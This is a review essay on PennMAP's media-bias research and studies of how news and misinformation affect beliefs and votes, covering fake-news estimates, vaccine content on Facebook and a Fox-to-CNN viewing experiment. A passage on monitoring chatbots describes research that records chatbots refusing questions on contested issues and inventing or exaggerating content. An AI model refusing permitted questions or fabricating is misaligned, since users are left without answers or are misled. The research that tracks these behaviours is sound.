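Rothschild's study of economic coverage has a better basis for comparing publishers, because they were all describing the same economy. According to the Computational Social Science Lab, he analysed about 200,000 articles from the landing pages of the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Fox News, Breitbart and HuffPost between 2015 and 2025. He looked at which economic statistics the articles used and how they presented them, focusing on the period around the 2024 election.

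Right-leaning publishers, especially Fox News and Breitbart, ran more negative economic stories while Biden was president. But the New York Times, as well as Breitbart, continued to cover inflation heavily after it had slowed.

A change in the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning publishers when the presidency changed hands would be better evidence of bias than more negative stories under Biden, since inflation reached a 40-year high in 2022. The data cover parts of four presidential terms, so researchers can also check whether a publisher treated similar unemployment or inflation figures differently under presidents of different parties. If it did, "bias" seems a reasonable word for the difference, though that wouldn't show which treatment was right. The inflation finding is harder to interpret, because prices stay high after inflation slows, and an editor could reasonably think readers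 still cared about them.

Calvin Isch, a doctoral student in the lab, compared 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020 with a baseline from outside the news, the death rates for 14 causes of death. Heart disease got one article for every 323 deaths, while terrorism got 36 articles for every death. A mismatch this large could distort people's sense of danger, though few people would want a newspaper to allocate coverage in proportion to deaths.

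### Opinion on a nonpartisan site

The Penn Center on Media, Technology and Democracy describes PennMAP as nonpartisan. In its introduction to the tool, PennMAP promises not to "attempt to divine the 'truth'" or to rank publications by how biased they are. The team says it has opinions about which stories matter most, and that these opinions are biased too.

The December post is hard to reconcile with that promise. It accuses the Times of contributing to a "distorted understanding of what truly mattered in the 2024 election", which depends on a judgment about what truly mattered. It also attributes to Kahn the idea that the amount of coverage measures an issue's importance, which would make Biden's age 10.9 times as important as Project 2025. Kahn had said only that the subject was important and deserved close attention.

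People on the right made the opposite complaint about the same year's coverage. In the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s and Trump’s age concerns ‘night and day’*, the commentator Joe Concha argued that Biden faced no national scrutiny over his mental fitness until late June 2024. The tool's data could test this claim, and an earlier post by Rothschild, Watts and Wang, *Joe Biden’s (but not Donald Trump’s) age*, suggests that he overstated it. The post noted that a poll about voters' worries over Biden's age had dominated the Times homepage on the first weekend of March.

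Researchers are entitled to political opinions, and the lab's annual report calls the blog posts editorials. Arguing with the Times doesn't make the researchers' labels less accurate. The greater risk is bias in what they choose to count. A conservative team with the same data might have compared coverage of Trump's trials with coverage of illegal border crossings and found an equally striking ratio. I think the project would be more convincing if it kept such posts off the tool's own website, or invited people with other politics to publish their own comparisons there.

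### How much of the 2021 plan exists

The dashboards are the furthest along of the four objectives in the 2021 proposal. The Media Bias Detector and the news consumption dashboard are both open to the public. Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 experts and surveyed 150 news consumers about the Media Bias Detector. Both groups found it useful and wanted humans to oversee the AI, but the experts trusted the AI less than the consumers did.

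The shared infrastructure is about half built. PennMAP has large collections of data on what publishers produce and what audiences consume, and some data from a weekly poll on what people absorb. The lab's list of data suppliers includes no voter files or donation records, which the proposal called for in order to study political action.

The larger gap is television, because the Media Bias Detector covers only websites. CNN and Fox News are among its 21 publishers, but the tool analyzes the articles on their sites, not what their presenters say on air. The lab estimates that Americans spent far more time on television news than on online news, so its flagship tool misses most of the news they consumed. The lab does study television separately, including in a comparison of cable and broadcast news, and Haider and colleagues expect to add television, podcasts and social media to the tool.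 Watts and Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at Penn, are also working on a way to monitor bias in television news over time.

Mass collaboration has begun, with outsiders able to use the dashboards and the labeled dataset of more than 140,000 articles from 2024. The team has also published its prompts, so other researchers can test its labels or try different ones. Exact replication may become difficult because the labels come from commercial models that OpenAI could withdraw. If the team has to switch models, the scores could also change even if the news does not.

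The underlying Nielsen, TVEyes and PeakMetrics data, however, are commercial products, so an outside researcher would normally need a licence or an arrangement with the lab. The Knight Foundation is paying to widen access to PennMAP data, according to *A MEDIATED Feed*, the news page of the Penn Center on Media, Technology and Democracy, which Watts co-directs. For now, most of the collaboration is within Penn. The centre's first 12 research grants, worth $160,000 in total, funded work led from Penn.

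The most developed industry partnerships are with companies that sell data. The proposal also expressed hope that technology platforms would let researchers test changes on real users, but the lab's 2025 list of partners includes no social media company.

### Monitoring chatbots

Penn MEDIATED now treats chatbots that answer questions about politics as part of the information ecosystem, something the 2021 proposal didn't have to deal with. In March 2026 it brought researchers and civil society groups together to compare ways of monitoring these chatbots, and it has since published a searchable guide to 71 papers on the subject. With Danaé Metaxa, a Penn computer scientist, and partners at Princeton, it is building a system to track language models' output on political issues over long periods. Companies can change a chatbot's behaviour without telling anyone, so a single test may soon be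 out of date.

The centre has also funded several smaller projects. Metaxa's AI Watchman, with Emma Lurie and Sorelle Friedler, records when chatbots refuse to answer questions on contested social issues. Elliot Pickens, Watts and Callison-Burch plan to trace political conversations with chatbots back to the original news articles, to see what the chatbots invented, exaggerated or left out. Rothschild isn't listed on either project, but the second applies the questions he and Watts asked about newspapers to chatbots.

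Studying chatbot answers will be harder than studying the homepage. Everyone who opens the Times homepage at 10 a.m. sees roughly the same stories, so one snapshot shows roughly what many readers saw. A chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and the earlier conversation, and most of those conversations are private.

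## Surveys and experiments: what news does to beliefs and votes

Audience panels record what people watched, and news archives record what publishers ran, but neither can show whether anyone changed their mind. Minutes of exposure don't measure influence, because a person may leave Fox News on while cooking and remember nothing, or cancel a vaccination after reading a single frightening headline.

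A simple model connects the two:

total impact = number of people exposed × average effect per exposure

In a hypothetical example, a false story that reaches 10,000 people and persuades one in 100 changes 100 minds, while a misleading story that reaches ten million and persuades only one in 1,000 changes 10,000. Panels can measure how many people a story reaches, and experiments can estimate what share of them it persuades.

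The multiplication works only if the people who see a story are about as persuadable as everyone else. The model overstates the impact of fake news if its heaviest readers already agree with it, and understates that impact if they are unusually easy to persuade.

### Fake news in the 2016 election

Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*. After the election, they showed survey respondents headlines from fake stories that had circulated and from "placebo" stories that the researchers had made up. About 15% of respondents recalled seeing the circulated stories, but about 14% recalled seeing the placebos, so most of the recall was probably false memory.

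On average, the share of people who remembered seeing a fake headline was 1.2 percentage points higher than the share who remembered a placebo headline. The average fake headline had about 386,000 Facebook shares, and all the fake stories in the researchers' database had 38 million. Scaling the 1.2 points up to all 38 million shares gives 1.14 fake stories seen and remembered per adult. To estimate each story's effect on votes, Allcott and Gentzkow used a figure from research on television advertising, in which one extra campaign ad changed vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.14 stories gives roughly 0.023 points, or "hundredths of a percentage point" in their words. Replacing the 1.2 points with 2.9, the top of their margin of error, still gives less than 0.06 points.

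The second factor is poorly supported, since nobody had measured how a fake story affects votes. Allcott and Gentzkow note that a report of the Pope endorsing Trump would surprise people more than an ordinary ad, and might persuade them more. Their count also leaves out stories that people saw and forgot. But it includes stories that readers didn't believe, and many readers of pro-Trump stories were going to vote for him anyway. Allcott and Gentzkow take no position on whether fake news decided the election.

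Watts and colleagues went further in 2021, describing this effect as about 100 times too small to change the result. The gap looks narrower. Clinton's easiest route to victory was to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and her largest losing margin among the three was just under 0.8 points, in Wisconsin. That margin is about 33 times the estimated effect, or 17 times if the fake stories moved voters directly from one candidate to the other. To change the result, the average fake story would still have had to be far more persuasive than a television ad, but not 100 times as persuasive.

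### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) later estimated both factors for the same material in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They ran experiments with 18,725 participants to see how vaccine stories affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 vaccine-related links, and accounted for how many people had seen each one. Rothschild wrote neither this study nor the 2017 one, but the vaccine study supports an argument that he and Watts had been making for years.

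Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* illustrates the comparison with two posts. One, flagged by fact-checkers, falsely claims that the vaccine contains tracking microchips. The other is an accurate article about a healthy young person who died after being vaccinated. Unflagged content that encouraged scepticism about vaccines had 46 times the impact of flagged misinformation. According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged content was less persuasive but much more widely seen. On the simple model, people must have seen it more than 46 times as often.

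Flagged posts may have had few views partly because flagging worked. According to EurekAlert!, fact-checking curbed the impact of conspicuous falsehoods but not of more ambiguous stories. The study therefore can't show that lies about vaccines would do little harm on a platform without fact-checkers. Unflagged posts also weren't necessarily accurate, because fact-checkers can't review everything.

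In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen the unflagged sceptical content. This is the least certain estimate in the study, because the experiments measured what people intended to do, and some who say they are less likely to get a vaccine will get it anyway.

### What people heard and absorbed in 2024

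The 2021 proposal called for regular polls on whether people had heard about events in the news and knew the main facts. The Computational Social Science Lab runs a simpler weekly survey with the polling company Pollfish, asking people how often they heard about various political topics in the past week. The lab's annual report describes the survey but gives no results.

Answers to such questions need care. In Allcott and Gentzkow's placebo test, 14% of people remembered headlines that never existed, so some will also remember hearing about topics that barely made the news. The lab could estimate the size of this error by adding a few invented topics.

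Party differences in news awareness are also hard to interpret. In 2024, for the seventh year in a row, the polling company Morning Consult found that more Democrats than Republicans said they had heard a lot about a typical news event. The gaps were widest for bad news about the other party. That could reflect what each side's favourite channels covered, what people noticed, or what they enjoyed remembering.

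Baird Howland, Rothschild and Watts have studied absorption over a longer period, focusing on narratives, the mental models people use to make sense of events, such as the idea that migrants bring crime. They collected the top 20 articles from Breitbart, Fox News, the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Guardian and HuffPost from 1 January to 5 November 2024. Software grouped the articles by narrative, and a GPT model labeled each narrative's partisanship, tone and consistency of message.

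Most narratives were negative, and overall they favoured Republicans, even at the New York Times. At Fox News, the same 20 narratives dominated 47% of articles. The team surveyed about 15,000 people in the weeks before the election and found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to absorb narratives. The lab concludes that repeated narratives affect readers much more than individual articles do.

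The study's design doesn't fully support that conclusion. Publishers may repeat a narrative because their readers already believe it, and researchers can't distinguish this from persuasion with a survey taken at one time. They would need to follow the same people for months, or randomly vary how often those people saw a narrative. So far the lab has released only a summary of the study, which doesn't include the size of the party difference.

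The closest published work is *On the Narrative Construction of Reality in Political Discourse* (2025), a Penn dissertation that Watts supervised. It found that between 2015 and 2024, right-wing publishers produced substantially more narratives than centre-left ones on many of the most important issues. This finding is about what publishers wrote and doesn't show what readers came to believe.

### Are lies more persuasive than selected facts?

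Rothschild, Watts, Amir Tohidi and Samar Haider tested how an article's tone and truthfulness affect its readers. They gave language models facts and quotations from real articles and had them write new articles that varied in both. Then 503 people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, read a selection and answered questions about their feelings and opinions. Biased but factual articles changed opinions about as much as fake ones did. The lab's summary is titled "Persuasive Effect of Framing Outweighs Factuality", which overstates this result.

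*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025), which Rothschild also co-authored, appears to be a later version with a more accurate title. It compared positive and negative articles that used selected facts, exaggerations or fabrications. Lying had a large effect, but no larger than that of selected true statements from mainstream reports.

The "no larger" finding is uncertain because, with 503 participants, a modest difference between the effects of lies and selected facts could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also measured reactions soon after reading, which may differ from what people still believe a month later.

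In four experiments reported in *Truth over falsehood*, Fay, Ransom and colleagues (2025) found that messages written to be true were more persuasive than messages written to be false, and that people were more willing to share the true ones. The experiments don't test the main concern raised in the 2021 proposal, because a message written to be true need not be selective or misleading.

The style of a news story also affects what readers remember. Andrew Trexler, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ran an experiment with 2,233 people on several common styles of political news, including clickbait, predictions and stories about partisan conflict. Readers remembered less from these than from articles that put information about policy and democratic norms first. This gives some support to Watts and Rothschild's complaint about horse-race coverage, which takes space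 from policy and may also leave readers with less to remember.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Comparing Fox viewers with CNN viewers reveals little about how either channel affects people, because the two audiences already differed. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla avoided this problem by paying a random group to switch channels. Rothschild has presented his audience research alongside Broockman but isn't an author of the experiment.

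According to CJR (2022), the pair recruited roughly 800 registered voters who averaged about 14 hours of Fox News a week and rarely watched CNN. About 92% identified as Republican. The researchers offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox, and quizzed them regularly to check that they were watching. This group averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week in September 2020, during the pandemic and a presidential campaign.

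*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025) found that even committed partisans learned from a channel they would normally avoid, and that watching it moderated attitudes. Broockman and Kalla attribute the learning to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the pair, describes this as networks choosing what to report according to whether it helps their side. This filtering is selection in the 2021 proposal's sense, and here it affected what people believed.

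The experiment can't separate the effect of more CNN from the effect of less Fox. Paid viewers who expect a quiz probably watch more closely than people who have the news on in the background. Broockman told The College Fix, a conservative news site, that participants went back to Fox and to their earlier beliefs once the payments stopped.

This reversal suggests that a month of different news has little lasting effect, but also that a channel may maintain its viewers' opinions by repeating its message every day. If so, a one-off experiment could miss much of the influence of regular viewing.

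Broockman and Kalla also challenge the idea that partisan channels reach only people who already agree with them. In the abstract of a companion paper, reprinted by Lewis (2024) in *Boxing In*, they argue that a channel's nonpolitical features can draw in people who don't fully share its slant, and that these people then form a habit of watching. Such viewers have more room to be persuaded than loyal partisans do, so the average effect of partisan television could be larger than people assume.

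### The dispute over harm

In 2024, Rothschild and Watts wrote a review in *Nature* with Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson, titled *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. They concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content online, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe of people motivated to look for it. They also argued that people in public debate exaggerate the role of algorithms and are too quick to blame social media for wider problems such as polarization.

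Their best argument is that if people seek out false stories because they already hold extreme views, the stories can't be the main source of those views. Large experiments on Facebook during the 2020 election also support this conclusion. In one, reshared posts increased the amount of political news that people saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs.

Critics think this sets up a false choice. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Thinking clearly about misinformation* that misinformation can be both a symptom and a cause of social problems. For example, a man who already distrusts elections may look for stories about fraud, and a false story may then persuade him to threaten an election official. Ullrich Ecker, a co-author, has made a similar case in *Nature* with other colleagues.

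A few thousand people can do serious damage even if the average person sees almost no misinformation. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) describes research on "supersharers" who played an outsized part in spreading fake news on Twitter around the 2020 election. Budak and her co-authors largely accept that small groups matter. They want platforms to concentrate on the people with the highest exposure, where they think the risk of real harm is greatest. It remains unclear how many of those people would have acted the same way without the false stories.

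Critics also point to repetition. *Illusory implications* reports three experiments in which people formed beliefs after only incidental exposure to false statements, so a small average exposure could matter if the same claim is repeated. But repetition should also strengthen misleading claims in mainstream news, which most people encounter far more often, so it is a reason to study both kinds of claim.

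The critics' argument about political leaders is harder to answer. Donald Trump didn't need fake news sites to spread his false claim that he won the 2020 election, because he could make it on live television. A study that counts visits to a list of unreliable websites would miss most of the claim's audience. Rothschild can reply that this is why he and Watts wanted to measure television and mainstream coverage. His study of 156 COVID hoaxes found that only a few attracted much interest. Those few then received extensive media coverage, which tended to highlight the hoax more than debunk it.

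But the stolen-election claim was an outright falsehood with major consequences. Even if a lie and selected facts are equally persuasive in a single article, the lie can give people a reason to act that the facts could not.

Low exposure to fake news is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people see little political content of any kind on their phones. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, cite a study of smartphone use during the 2024 election in which the median participant saw election-related terms for 21 seconds a day. If a few seconds of fake news are too few to matter, then by the same reasoning most real election news on phones doesn't matter either. Judging whether fake news matters requires an estimate of the average effect per exposure, and nobody has a good one for the most committed consumers of misinformation.

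### From beliefs to votes

Rothschild's own group has produced the least evidence on political action, the fourth layer of the 2021 proposal. One of the lab's studies shows why changes in belief can't be used to measure it. Tohidi gave climate articles to people with different views and found that the articles changed sceptics' attitudes more than participants had expected, but the sceptics didn't go on to donate to climate causes or adopt greener habits.

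Some political scientists doubt that news influences voting much. Kalmoe argues in *Making News That's Better for Democracy* that most voters do fine by relying on long-standing party loyalties and the endorsements of groups they trust. On this view, news may inform activists and entertain political hobbyists, but it rarely guides what ordinary people do.

That is probably right about most voters, but the rest can decide an election. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies introduced Fox News in some American towns but not others. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared these towns in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) and found that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. This is roughly 17 to 30 times Allcott and Gentzkow's estimate for fake news in 2016. The elections and methods differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it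 lends some support to Rothschild's view that researchers should pay more attention to television.

Older evidence also links broadcasting to political behaviour. *Stories in Action*, a review of research on narratives, reports that American counties with better access to radio in the 1930s had higher turnout. In Germany, areas with better radio access gave the Nazis less support while broadcasts were pro-democratic, and more once Hitler controlled them. Radio's effect depended on what was broadcast, which is a good reason to measure content as well as audience size.

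News can also prompt people to speak up. King, Schneer and White (2017) tested this in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. In their experiment, 48 mostly small news outlets agreed to publish stories on particular subjects at times the researchers chose at random. Over the following week, the extra Twitter posts about each policy area came to about 63% of a normal day's total. Posting is much easier than voting, however, and an increase in one doesn't always come with an increase in the other.

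In an experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott, Gentzkow, Nyhan and many others paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks (*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, 2024). Those users took part in politics less, mainly online, but their turnout hardly changed. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, though the result fell short of the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removed friends' posts, advertising and everything else along with the news, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of news.

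The missing study would connect individuals' viewing records to whether they voted. Broockman and Kalla's companion paper has already linked viewing data with administrative and survey records, so the matching is feasible. Rothschild and Watts have the viewing data but would still need voter files. They would also need people's viewing to differ for some reason unrelated to politics. Economists studying cable news have used channel numbers, because people tend to watch channels with low numbers more.
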